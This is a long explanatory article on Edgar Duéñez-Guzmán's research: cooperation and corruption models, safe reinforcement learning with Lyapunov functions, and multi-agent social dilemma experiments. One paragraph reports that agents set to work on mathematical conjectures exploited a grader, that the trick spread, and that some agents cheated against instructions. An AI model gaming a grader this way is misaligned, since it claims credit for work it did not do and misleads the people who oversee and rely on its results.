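# Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán's work on cooperation, safe reinforcement learning and appropriateness in AI

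## His career and the evolutionary models behind his view of cooperation

Edgar A. Duéñez-Guzmán is an AI researcher at Google DeepMind. His main subject is cooperation, and he works on multi-agent systems, which are groups of learning programs in which each program's results depend on what the others do. He previously worked in biology, where he helped build mathematical models of how apes form alliances and how punishment can hold a society together. His later work, nearly all of it co-authored, covers safety limits for learning programs, experiments with simulated societies and a theory of what makes behavior appropriate.

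Duéñez-Guzmán gives his fullest account of his career in *Realising scientists are the real superheroes* (2022), an interview published by his employer, DeepMind. He grew up in Mexico, where a computer science degree did not seem feasible to him, so he studied mathematics and wrote his university thesis on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on other people's choices. He then earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Tennessee. His dissertation, *Biological Simulations and Biologically Inspired Adaptive Systems* (2009), covers topics from alliances among primates to the possible hybrid origin of a butterfly species, and includes theorems about the limits of general-purpose optimisation methods. He says he fell in love with biology while creating the simulations, and he stayed in academic research to study how cooperation and altruism evolve. *Evolving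 Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (2012), which he wrote with Suzanne Sadedin, lists his affiliations as Harvard and the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium.

He then joined Google to work on Search. He was one of the first people DeepMind hired for its new California office, and he eventually moved to London to do research full time. In August 2022, DeepMind described him as a research engineer on its Multi-Agent Research team. The May 2024 text of *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, on which he is first of five authors, still lists him at Google DeepMind.

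In the recruitment interview, he calls cooperation the key to humanity's success as a species and describes the poor response to climate change as a failure to cooperate. He wants the benefits of AI "shared broadly, rather than kept by a tiny number of people". His example is WaveNet, a speech system he worked on, which gave the Google Assistant its voice and later gave a voice back to people with degenerative diseases such as ALS. He is more guarded about safety, saying that people must decide together what kind of AI they want and make sure that it is safe and beneficial, but that "we don't have a perfect definition of what this means". He states these aims only briefly in the interview, and the arguments are in the papers.

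### Social dilemmas and alliances

Cooperation needs explaining because it often disadvantages the one who cooperates. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1. A player therefore gets more by defecting whatever the other does, 4 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Two players who follow this reasoning get nothing when they could have had 2 each. A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

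Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that observes a situation and acts in it, by trial and error. The agent chooses actions based on what it has observed, using a rule called its policy. It receives a number called a reward for acting, much like a payoff in a game, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. If two such agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma and each learns only from its own reward, they will tend to learn to defect. Evolutionary models work in a similar way, except that a successful strategy spreads through a population by inheritance or imitation.

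*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) presents the earliest of Duéñez-Guzmán's models. It examines how a group of unequal fighters could become a society of equals, as may have happened between ape-like ancestors and human hunter-gatherers. In the simulation, each individual has a positive or negative affinity for every other. When two individuals fight, others who notice may join in, and they are more likely to help a fighter for whom they have a higher affinity. A coalition's power is the average strength of its members times the square of their number, so size matters more than strength. After the fight, affinities change, in the standard setting by +1 among winners, +0.5 among losers and −0.5 between opponents, and all of them fade with time. Small changes in group size, in how many fights individuals notice or in how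 slowly affinities fade could tip the group abruptly from no alliances to at least one whose members always backed each other. This did not make the group equal, because members of different alliances could fare very differently. Equality came when newcomers inherited the social ties of a parent or role model. Larger alliances then won more, left more heirs and could absorb everyone within several generations, though some of these all-inclusive alliances broke up through internal conflict once no outsiders remained. Gavrilets and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether apes and humans fall on opposite sides of the tipping point.

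### Punishers who cheat

Nobody in the alliance model sacrifices anything for the group, since the winning side shares the spoils. Punishment is harder to explain because it takes effort and risks retaliation, so a person who cooperates but leaves punishment to others does better than one who punishes. Selection should then remove the punishers, and the defectors should return.

Francisco Úbeda, an evolutionary biologist at Tennessee, and Duéñez-Guzmán proposed a solution in *Power and Corruption* (2011). If punishers can themselves defect and suffer less for it than ordinary people do, what they gain by cheating makes up for what they lose by punishing, and fear of them keeps everyone else cooperative. *Egypt week corruption and cooperation* (2011), a blog post from the month when protests broke out in Egypt, explained that societies can function with some inequality and some hypocrisy in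 their leaders, but that too much of either is incompatible with collective action. A press report went further in its headline, *Researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society* (2010). Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán had come close to that claim themselves, writing that economic policy may "use corruption to the advantage of a society".

A year later Duéñez-Guzmán took much of this back. He and Sadedin pointed out that corruption in fact goes together with more crime, less trust and slower economic development. Some ant colonies also have widespread punishment and hardly any cheats. So they made one small addition to the game, a payment e from cooperators to punishers. In people, this might be no more than a slight rise in status for someone who gets angry at injustice. According to the paper, Duéñez-Guzmán did the design and the simulations, and he and Sadedin both did the analysis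 and the writing.

The game has four strategies. Cooperators (C) cooperate and never punish, and defectors (D) defect and never punish. Cooperative punishers (H) cooperate and punish anyone who defects. Defecting punishers (K), who represent corrupt officials, defect and punish other defectors. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation earns each player r = 2, cheating a cooperator earns t = 4, and the cheated cooperator gets s = −1. A player who punishes loses c. When punished, an ordinary defector loses p and a defecting punisher loses q. The table shows what the row player earns from each kind of partner, using the paper's values of c = 0.2 and e = 0.01, with p = 5 and q = 3 picked from the simulated range of 1 to 10.

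| | Meets C | Meets D | Meets H | Meets K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | r = 2 | −s = −1 | r − e = 1.99 | −s − e = −1.01 |
| **D** | t = 4 | 0 | t − p = −1 | −p = −5 |
| **H** | r + e = 2.01 | −s − c = −1.2 | r = 2 | −s − c = −1.2 |
| **K** | t + e = 4.01 | −c = −0.2 | t − q = 1 | −q − c = −3.2 |

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. The share xᵢ of strategy i changes at the rate xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx], where A is the payoff table, (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i and xᵀAx is the population average. A state is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

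Universal defection is always stable. The column headed "Meets D" shows why: a defector among defectors earns 0, and every other strategy earns less.

Corruption is stable when p > q + c, meaning that the fine on an ordinary cheat exceeds the fine on a cheating punisher plus the cost of punishing. Those who punish must therefore be privileged. The condition holds here, since 5 > 3.2. If q + c is smaller than s + e, the whole population consists of defecting punishers. Otherwise, as here, they live alongside cooperators and exploit them. With the values in the table, about 48% of the population are defecting punishers and 52% are cooperators, and everybody earns about 0.56 on average. Corruption helps in the sense that this is more than the 0 they would earn under universal defection.

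Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin call the third state righteousness: a population of cooperative punishers. It is stable when both p and q exceed t − r, the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, which is 2 in this case. Each member earns 2, while a defector who turns up earns −1, a defecting punisher 1 and a plain cooperator 1.99. The last of these figures depends entirely on the payment e. Without it, cooperators and cooperative punishers would earn exactly the same and nothing would hold the mixture in place. (If q falls slightly below t − r, to no less than about 1.95 with these numbers, righteousness survives with a few defecting punishers in it.)

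With p = 5 and q = 3, all three states are stable, and which one a society is in depends on its history. If q rises to 5, so that officials and citizens face the same fine, corruption is no longer stable but righteousness still is.

In the simulations, populations that started close to full cooperation never reached righteousness and ended in defection or corruption instead. The payoffs in the first column of the table show why. Among cooperators, a defector earns 4 and a defecting punisher 4.01, while a cooperative punisher earns only 2.01. Both kinds of cheat therefore multiply quickly, while honest punishers gain almost nothing. Once cheats make up roughly 5% of the population, honest punishers lose more by punishing them than they receive in payment, and fall behind even plain cooperators. Populations that started close to universal corruption did better. Defecting punishers do each other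 a great deal of damage there, which lets cooperators and cooperative punishers grow side by side, and there may be enough cooperative punishers by the time it becomes profitable again to cheat cooperators. Up to 80% of these runs ended in righteousness, most often when the two fines were equal and both were high.

Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin draw policy advice from this result. Strong and equal punishment gives a corrupt society its best chance of change, while punishing officials much more harshly than everyone else lowers that chance. In their words, "the path to righteousness starts with fairness, not with vengeance". The mathematics supports this advice within their game, but it is a suggestion for real societies, because they did not estimate e, p or q from any actual population and the correlations they cite would also fit other explanations of why corruption does harm. They also found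 a weakness in the righteous state. Once defection has disappeared, cooperators who stop making the payment are at no disadvantage. They can then take over by chance, which returns the society to the older game, where only defection or corruption can last.

### Bribery and the strength of central power

Corruption can also mean that cheats bribe the authorities. Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2014) modelled that case in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* and reached a much less favourable conclusion about corruption than Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán did. They started from an earlier result by Sigmund and colleagues that central punishment, which players fund in advance like a police force, drives out punishment by individuals and keeps cooperation stable.

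In their example, five players can each pay 1 into a common pot, which is tripled and split equally among them. A player gets back only 0.6 of each unit they pay in, so free-riding is tempting. Some players punish free-riders themselves. Others fund a central authority that fines everyone who doesn't fund it, including those who cooperate and do their own punishing. Abdallah and colleagues then added corruptors, who contribute nothing and buy immunity from the authority for less than honest members pay.

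With a weak central authority, individual punishers made up about 93% of the population in the long run. With a strong one, 35% of the population paid into the central pool, 20% stayed out of the game and 19% were corruptors. The harsh central fines had reduced the individual punishers, the only ones nobody could bribe, to about 10%. Cooperation returned under a strong authority only when the researchers allowed a hybrid strategy of paying dues and also punishing free-riders directly. Players using it made up 96% of the population.

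Harsher punishment helps in the 2012 model and does harm in this one, but the two results are compatible because the models raise different fines. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin raise the fines on people who defect, while Abdallah and colleagues raise a fine that also falls on honest people who enforce the rules without the state's permission. The models do disagree about the effect of corruption. In the 2011 game, the gains from corruption sustain enforcement, whereas in the bribery game corruption makes enforcement ineffective and the corrupt exploit the people who fund it. Which model fits a given country depends on whether its officials cheat but still punish, or take bribes not to punish.

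Later models give different results on how unequal power affects cooperation. In *Hypocrisy and Corruption*, powerful individuals can punish more readily and escape punishment more easily. Punishment again sustains high levels of altruism, though some punishing strategies are less virtuous than others. In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) report that unequal power destabilizes reciprocity, the habit of repaying cooperation with cooperation. The idea that approval and disapproval stabilize behavior returns in another form in Duéñez-Guzmán's theory of appropriateness.

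### From evolution to artificial intelligence

In November 2023, a decade after the punishment models, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that uses evolutionary biology to make a claim about AI as a whole. DeepMind lists it under an earlier title, *No agent is an island* (2023). The article combines findings from biology and machine learning into an argument about where new knowledge comes from, and contains no new experiment or theorem.

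They argue that the bottleneck in AI is moving from absorbing data to generating new data. AI systems have improved as their training data grew, but a fixed body of data limits what they can learn. For example, a program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. Reinforcement learning agents can get around this limit because they produce fresh data whenever they act, but in small, unchanging worlds they end up repeating the same actions in the same places and stop learning. Language models that train naively on their own output lose the rarer parts of the original data.

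Evolution did not get stuck in this way. Duéñez-Guzmán and his co-authors call what it achieved "compounding innovation", in which each improvement changes the environment and so creates the next thing worth learning. An agent then explores simply by pursuing its advantage, because its rivals and partners keep changing what counts as an advantage. The researchers find three sources of compounding innovation in nature but concede that each runs out.

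Collective living is the simplest. Animals that live close together compete, and competition pushes some of them towards food or habits that the others have neglected. It also starts arms races, as when faster cheetahs lead to faster gazelles. Game-playing programs that train against copies of themselves benefit from the same effect, because their opponents start as beginners and improve as they do. But competition alone often fails to produce cooperative outcomes. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the useful strategies also narrow as players improve, until only a small set remains that beat each other in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors, and the players stop encountering anything new.

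Individuals in social relationships remember who is who, so they can return favours, form coalitions, cheat selectively and learn to spot cheats. This may have driven the growth of intelligence. Individuals can also copy each other, but copying takes less effort than inventing, so imitators may crowd out inventors until little remains worth copying. Duéñez-Guzmán and his coauthors argue that current social-learning algorithms have the same problem, because they can only pass on behaviour that some agent already shows.

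The third source is what biologists call a major transition, in which units that once lived separately become parts of a larger one, such as cells in a body or ants in a colony. The larger unit can resolve social dilemmas among its parts by changing what each of them experiences, so that cooperation becomes the better choice. But simple parts are easier to control, and over time the parts become simpler and less intelligent, which limits the new data they can produce. The argument relies on human culture being an exception. Language lets people build on the discoveries of earlier generations, and institutions align people's incentives through reputation, punishment and money, while individuals stay intelligent and free to move between groups.

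Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that each mechanism has had only partial success in AI and propose that a system combining all three is more likely to work. This is a conjecture, because mechanisms that each stop producing progress on their own would not obviously sustain it together, and the only example of the combination working is human history. The proposal does suggest a research programme, which includes Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents among unfamiliar partners.

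In 2026 AI systems solved long-open problems in mathematics, which is a harder test for the argument than anything available in 2023. Because a computer can check a formal proof, a single model can attempt a problem, get a reliable verdict and learn from it without any society around it. If the new results came about that way, there is a route to new knowledge that the three sources leave out. If they came from many agents building on each other's partial results, they are evidence for the social path. Which of these happened cannot be determined from the finished proofs alone. Mathematics is also a special case, because a theorem follows from axioms that people have already written down. The original point still holds for the double-slit experiment, whose result did not follow from anything in the libraries, so a person or machine had to observe it.

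Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reported that DeepMind set 100 agents running on its Gemini model to work on 71 mathematical conjectures that year. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Against instructions, 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. An innovation spread between agents, as one would expect from the 2023 argument, but it was a way of getting credit without doing the mathematics. Duéñez-Guzmán and his co-authors had mentioned the same hazard in simulated evolution, where competition produced solutions that surprised researchers by exploiting badly specified goals. The agents that reported the cheating look a little like the cooperative punishers of 2012, though reporting a cheat does not by itself make cheating unprofitable.

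## Mathematical guarantees for safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and a robot that learns this way can wreck itself. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018), on which Duéñez-Guzmán is the third of four authors, aims to keep an agent safe both during and after learning. It defines a policy as safe if the total harm it does over a run stays, on average, under a fixed limit. This definition is narrow enough to prove theorems about.

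Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the agent is in some state x, such as a position on a map, and chooses an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step has an ordinary cost, such as time or fuel, which is a negative reward, and a safety cost d(x), which might be 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. Let C and D be the expected totals of the ordinary and safety costs over a run that starts in state x₀. The task is to find the policy with the lowest C among those with D ≤ d₀, where d₀ is the limit.

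The limit can also apply to a probability. Chow and colleagues show how to add a marker to the state that records whether the agent has entered a hazardous region, and assign a cost of 1 to the first entry only. D is then the probability of ever entering the region, so a limit of 0.01 allows at most a 1% chance.

The standard solution, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a penalty. The agent minimises C + λ(D − d₀), where λ sets the penalty per unit of D. As with the fines in the punishment models, a penalty that is too low makes breaking the rule worthwhile, while one that is too high makes the agent needlessly cautious. Training therefore adjusts λ along with the policy, raising λ while D is over the limit. In theory, this process eventually converges to the best safe policy. Until then, any intermediate policy may be unsafe, and the agent has to act on these policies to learn.

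A stricter approach divides the limit among the steps. With a limit of 10 and runs of up to 20 steps, no action may lead to an expected safety cost above 0.5 at the next step. This keeps the agent safe throughout, but it forbids an action with a 60% chance of hitting an obstacle even if the rest of the run carries no risk.

### A safety budget for each state

The 2018 method starts from a baseline, a policy that is already within the limit, such as one that keeps a robot as far as possible from every obstacle. From the baseline it constructs a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Here the function L(x) acts as a safety budget for the rest of the run from state x. It is never negative, and it meets three conditions:

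- At the start, L(x₀) ≤ d₀, so the budget is within the limit.
- At the end of the run, L = 0.
- At every other state, d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x), where x′ is the next state under the baseline and E means the average. The budget must cover the safety cost here plus the average budget needed from the next state on.

The agent may now switch to any policy that passes the same budget check at every state, with x′ as the next state under the new policy. To see why such a policy is safe, apply the check at the start, then at the next state, and so on until the run ends:

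d₀ ≥ L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + E[L(x₁)] ≥ d(x₀) + E[d(x₁)] + E[L(x₂)] ≥ … ≥ D

L is 0 at the end, so the last budget drops out and only the expected total safety cost D remains. A program can therefore check the limit on the whole run one state at a time.

The simplest choice for L is the baseline's own expected future safety cost. This meets the conditions, but a new policy could then never raise the expected future cost above the baseline's in any state, even if the baseline's total is below the limit. Chow and colleagues therefore add an extra amount ε to each step's safety cost when they calculate L. The agent never incurs this extra cost, which only loosens the constraint. If ε is the same in every state, its largest permissible value is the limit minus the baseline's expected total safety cost, divided by the expected number of steps under the baseline.

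Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline's expected safety cost is 4 and a run lasts 20 steps on average. Then ε = (10 − 4)/20 = 0.3 per step, and the budget at the start is 4 + 20 × 0.3 = 10, exactly the limit. In a state with no safety cost of its own, from which the baseline needs 10 more steps with an expected further cost of 2, the budget is 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5. Under the baseline, the next state's budget averages 4.7. If a shortcut leads to states whose budgets average 5.2, the agent may take it at most 60% of the time, since 0.4 × 4.7 + 0.6 × 5.2 = 5.

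A safe baseline is enough to guarantee safety but not optimality, because the best policy within the limit might fail the budget check somewhere. Chow and colleagues prove that if the baseline is close enough to an optimal policy, an optimal policy will pass the check for a suitable L. Ordinary dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each state from the value of the states that follow, will then find it. The closeness condition is severe. In the example above, if every run lasts exactly 20 steps and no step has a safety cost above 1, it requires 2 × 20 × distance ≤ 0.3, so the baseline and the optimal policy could differ in at most 0.75% of their choices in any state. Checking the condition also requires estimating the distance to a policy that nobody has found yet, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

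The practical algorithms therefore improve the baseline repeatedly. In each round, safe policy iteration calculates L for the current policy, finds the lowest-cost choice that passes the check in each state, and uses the resulting policy as the new baseline. Every policy in the sequence stays within the limit, and none has a higher ordinary cost than the one before. Safe value iteration updates its estimates of future cost directly. It also stays within the limit, but neither algorithm is certain to reach the optimum.

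Both algorithms require known probabilities of moving between states, and few enough states to go through one by one. For larger problems, Chow and colleagues built two deep-learning versions, safe DQN and safe DPI. Neural networks estimate the ordinary cost, the safety cost and the number of steps remaining, and another network learns to imitate the choices that pass the check. Safe DQN estimates the value of the best permitted actions, while safe DPI estimates the value of the actions the current policy takes. The proofs apply to these versions only to the extent that the networks' estimates are accurate.

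### The grid-world tests

In the test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal on the far side of a 25-by-25 grid in as few moves as possible. Each move had a 5% chance of going off course. The vehicle could drive over obstacles, at a safety cost of 1 each time. In the standard setting, obstacles filled 30% of the grid and the safety cost limit was 5.

In the first experiments, the researchers gave the algorithms all the probabilities and varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50%. Safe policy iteration always stayed within the limit and performed well. Safe value iteration also stayed within the limit, but its routes got worse as the number of obstacles grew. The Lagrangian method found near-optimal routes in most settings but began to break the limit on crowded grids. Methods with stricter substitute constraints, including the step-by-step limit, were safe but hardly improved on the baseline.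 Linear programming can solve a known CMDP exactly, but it took more than 9,500 seconds on a 60 by 60 grid. Safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds (about 60 rounds of 25 seconds each), and safe value iteration took about 5,000.

In the second set of experiments, the agents had to learn the probabilities by driving, and some saw only an image of the map. Safe DQN and safe DPI learned good routes, in some cases about as good as those of agents with no safety limit. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and broke the limit more, even after an extensive search for the best λ. However, to make the task harder, the researchers started all the agents from a random policy instead of the safe baseline that the proof requires. Chow and colleagues report that once their algorithms had found a safe policy, all later ones remained safe. This supports the claim that the method preserves safety,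 but the agents first had to find a safe policy by trial and error.

### From grids to robots

A robot has to choose speeds and steering angles from a continuous range, so it cannot compare its options one by one. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum et al., 2019) presents two ways to apply the budget check to such continuous choices. Duéñez-Guzmán is the fourth of its five authors.

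Parameter projection restricts each training update to changes that satisfy the check. The updates change the neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its policy. The algorithm can't check infinitely many states, so it uses a linear approximation of the check, averaged over states from recent runs.

Action projection applies the check whenever the agent acts. The network outputs an action, and a final "safety layer" replaces it with the nearest action that passes. When there is only one constraint, a single formula gives that action. Suppose the baseline would drive at 1 metre per second, each additional metre per second adds 0.5 to the expected safety cost, and ε is 0.3. The highest permitted speed is then 1 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.6 metres per second, so if the network outputs 2, the robot drives at 1.6.

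The main alternative was constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 method by Achiam and colleagues that also aims to keep the agent safe during training. Chow and colleagues showed that with a constant ε, parameter projection leads to the same constraint as CPO, but it omits CPO's line search, which shortens an update that goes too far. In the experiments they used their own parameter projection in place of CPO, so they compared action projection with a close variant of CPO. The original might have done better, because the line search helps it stay within its limit.

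In four simulated tasks, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit, a point had to circle without leaving a safe zone, and a point and a four-legged "ant" each had to collect objects while avoiding bombs. The Lyapunov methods quickly brought the safety cost below its limit and kept it there. With the Lagrangian method, the cost hovered around the limit, and the unconstrained agents exceeded it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and exceeded the limit less.

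In the next, harder test, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal it could not see, using laser distance readings, while limiting the total energy of its collisions. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the limit more often than the other methods, but at the end of training every method, including the Lyapunov ones, exceeded the limit on average. Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit.

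They then took a policy trained in simulation with action projection and ran it on a real Fetch robot in an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. The robot covered 500 metres over five repetitions of 12 tasks, avoided people and fixed obstacles, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped. They tested no other method on the robot for comparison, and because the policy had learned in simulation, the trial did not test whether a real robot can learn safely.

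Chow, Nachum and colleagues used more cautious wording in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, the version for the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. They promise "near-safe" policies instead of the safe ones promised in the earlier text. In a footnote, they add that control theorists define safety more strictly, in terms of constraints that the system must always satisfy.

### How far the guarantee reaches

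That stricter meaning matters because a CMDP limits only an average. If half of all runs hit no obstacles and the other half hit ten, the average is five and the policy meets a limit of five. The budget L(x) also depends only on where the agent is, so an agent that has already hit nine obstacles is allowed as many more as one that has hit none. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, draw the same distinction between limits on expected cost and rules that hold at every step. A limit of zero would remove the difference in theory, since nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are practically always zero. But it would require a baseline that never touches a hazard, and it would leave no unused allowance for improving on that baseline.

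The guarantee also covers only what the safety cost measures. The navigation robot's cost depended on its speed at impact, regardless of what it hit, so the design allowed gentle contact. Collision energy is easy to measure, but Duéñez-Guzmán and his co-authors later argued that social rules do not reduce to a single cost.

A safe starting policy can be just as hard to provide. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) started their experiments with random policies, and every method violated the constraints early on. They concluded that "it is impossible to be 100% safe without some knowledge".

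Satija and colleagues also criticised the Lyapunov method for relying on closeness to an unknown optimal policy, and for using a constant ε in practice where the theory calls for something more precise. Their alternative estimates the safety cost an agent has typically built up by the time it reaches a state and adds it to the expected future cost. It requires only that each policy be close to the previous one. Each method has an advantage here, because Chow and colleagues need closeness only to prove optimality, while Satija and colleagues need it to prove safety and do not prove optimality. In direct comparisons on a 12 by 12 grid, the newer method kept to the safety limit better but earned somewhat less reward. It also did better in most of the simulated robot tasks, though in one task some runs got stuck with unsafe policies.

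In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2025) object that the Lyapunov methods do not guarantee how well the final policy performs. The 2018 theorem gives such a guarantee only when the baseline is already nearly optimal. Ni and Kamgarpour's method adds the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the reward. This term falls without bound as the margin shrinks to zero, which pushes the policy away from the limit. Under certain assumptions about the policy network, they prove that with high probability every policy during training is safe and the last one is close to optimal. Their method needs more data than the best comparable method that permits violations during training. The limit still applies to an average, and the agent must still start within it because the logarithm of a negative margin is undefined.

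The Lyapunov approach is now one branch of a larger field. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) builds on both papers and credits them with a systematic way to construct Lyapunov functions, which are hard to design. Kushwaha and Biron list remaining weaknesses: sometimes no policy passes the check, projection can distort and slow learning, and strict checks can make an agent too cautious. They also report that since 2022 the most active work has combined Lyapunov functions with barrier functions, which mark out a safe region and keep the system from leaving it.

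CMDPs remain a standard framework, and researchers now apply them to several agents learning at once. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) proposes five open problems, three of which concern such groups. The budget check assumes that an action's consequences have fixed probabilities, but when other agents are also learning, changes in their behavior alter those probabilities.

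## Experiments with learning agents in simulated social dilemmas

It is hard to prove theorems about several agents learning at once, so researchers often let agents learn in a small simulated world and measure what happens. Duéñez-Guzmán's experiments of this kind mostly use mixed-motive settings, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

### Agents that care about others' rewards

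One way out of a social dilemma is to change what the agents want. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, did this with social value orientation (SVO), a term from psychology for how much weight someone gives to others' rewards relative to their own. Duéñez-Guzmán is the fourth of six authors. They describe any division of rewards by an angle:

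θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, its SVO, and learns to maximise

U = r − w × |SVO − θ|

where r is its own reward and w sets how much the target matters. An agent with an SVO of 45° is therefore worse off whenever the division is unequal, even in its own favour.

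The agents played in groups of five, drawn from populations of 30, and received a reward of 1 for each apple they collected. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples never recovers once someone takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. The researchers compared uniform populations, whose members all had the same social value orientation (SVO), with mixed ones, whose SVOs varied around an average. The equality measure runs from 0, when one agent gets all the reward, to 1, when all agents get the same amount.

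| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total but divided it very unequally. Most of them worked for the group, while a few specialised in eating the apples nobody else wanted. Overall, the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). McKee and colleagues concluded that diversity produces agents with more general skills.

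However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. No uniform population had an SVO of 75°, so the mixed populations with that average may have succeeded because their agents were generous without being completely selfless. The two groups share only one average, 45°, and mixing made little difference to the total there. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of SVOs slightly raised the median in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but had no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

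The link between SVO and behaviour is clearer. In one successful mixed population per game, agents with a higher SVO more often left the last apples unpicked, kept further from each other, cleaned more and went to the river while there were still apples to collect.

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested whether training with partners of varied social value orientation (SVO) prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners. Duéñez-Guzmán is the last of the paper's nine authors. The team trained agents with SVOs from −15° (slightly competitive) to 75° or more, then stopped their learning. They next trained a selfish newcomer against these agents and tested it with unfamiliar partners. For comparison, they trained other newcomers against selfish partners only.

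Training with varied partners helped newcomers a little in Stag Hunt. In this game, two players who both hunt a stag get 4 each, a player who hunts a hare always gets 2, and a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Newcomers trained with selfish partners always hunted hares, while those trained with varied partners learned to match what their partner did. The newcomers trained with varied partners scored 0.88 and the others scored 0.86, on a scale where 1 means the best result in every test.

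In Chicken, where it is best to give way to a bold partner, newcomers also learned to adapt to their partners but scored lower, 0.70 against 0.75. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they always defected, and scored 0.74 against 0.78. None of their training partners had made cooperation conditional on being treated well, so defection was the best reply to all of them. In a fourth game, about sharing mushrooms, varied SVOs made almost no difference. Practising with earlier, less skilled versions of the same partners helped much more, raising scores from 0.62 to 0.76 with varied partners and from 0.61 to 0.85 with selfish ones.

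### Choosing partners by colour

An agent can also learn a prejudice from its training partners. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) studied what economists call statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by a visible trait that has been associated with good or bad behaviour in the past, without any dislike of the group. Duéñez-Guzmán is the first of twelve authors, who also include Sadedin, his co-author on the corruption model.

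They first calculated what an agent would earn on average if it picked a partner for each of eight rounds, earned 3 with a cooperator and 0 with a defector, and had a 50% chance of picking a cooperator by colour. An agent that always goes by colour earns 12. One that also drops partners who defect and keeps those who cooperate earns about 21. One that watches everyone during the first round and then picks only known cooperators earns 22.5, close to the maximum of 24. Over two rounds, the three strategies earn 3, 3.75 and 4.5, so attention to individuals increases earnings more when there are more rounds.

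The researchers built a boat race to see what agents would learn. Six players, each purple or teal, pair up to row across a river to reach apples. A pair moves quickly if both players paddle. A player can also flail, which is slow but safe and reduces a paddling partner's reward by 0.5. Every player wears a unique badge, so an agent could remember individuals.

The learning agent trained in a community of 20 fixed players. Half were always purple and half always cooperated, but the link between the two varied. At one extreme all purple players cooperated and all teal players defected, and in the middle colour predicted nothing. The researchers then put the agent among new players whose colour and behaviour were unrelated, and counted whom it shared a boat with over 50 episodes. With P and T for purple and teal, and c and d for cooperators and defectors, their discrimination index is

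D = |Pc − Tc| + |Pd − Td| − |Pc − Pd| − |Tc − Td|

The score is positive if the agent chooses partners more by colour than by behaviour. An agent that shares a boat with 25 purple cooperators, 25 purple defectors and no teal partners scores 50, while an agent that chooses at random usually scores between −10 and 10.

All agents from highly biased communities discriminated by colour, and some came close to the highest possible index. The averages below show what reduced this discrimination. "Memory" means an LSTM, a network component that can carry information over time.

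| Agent | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No memory, 8 races | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Memory, 2 races | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Memory, 8 races | 6.8 | 4.6 |

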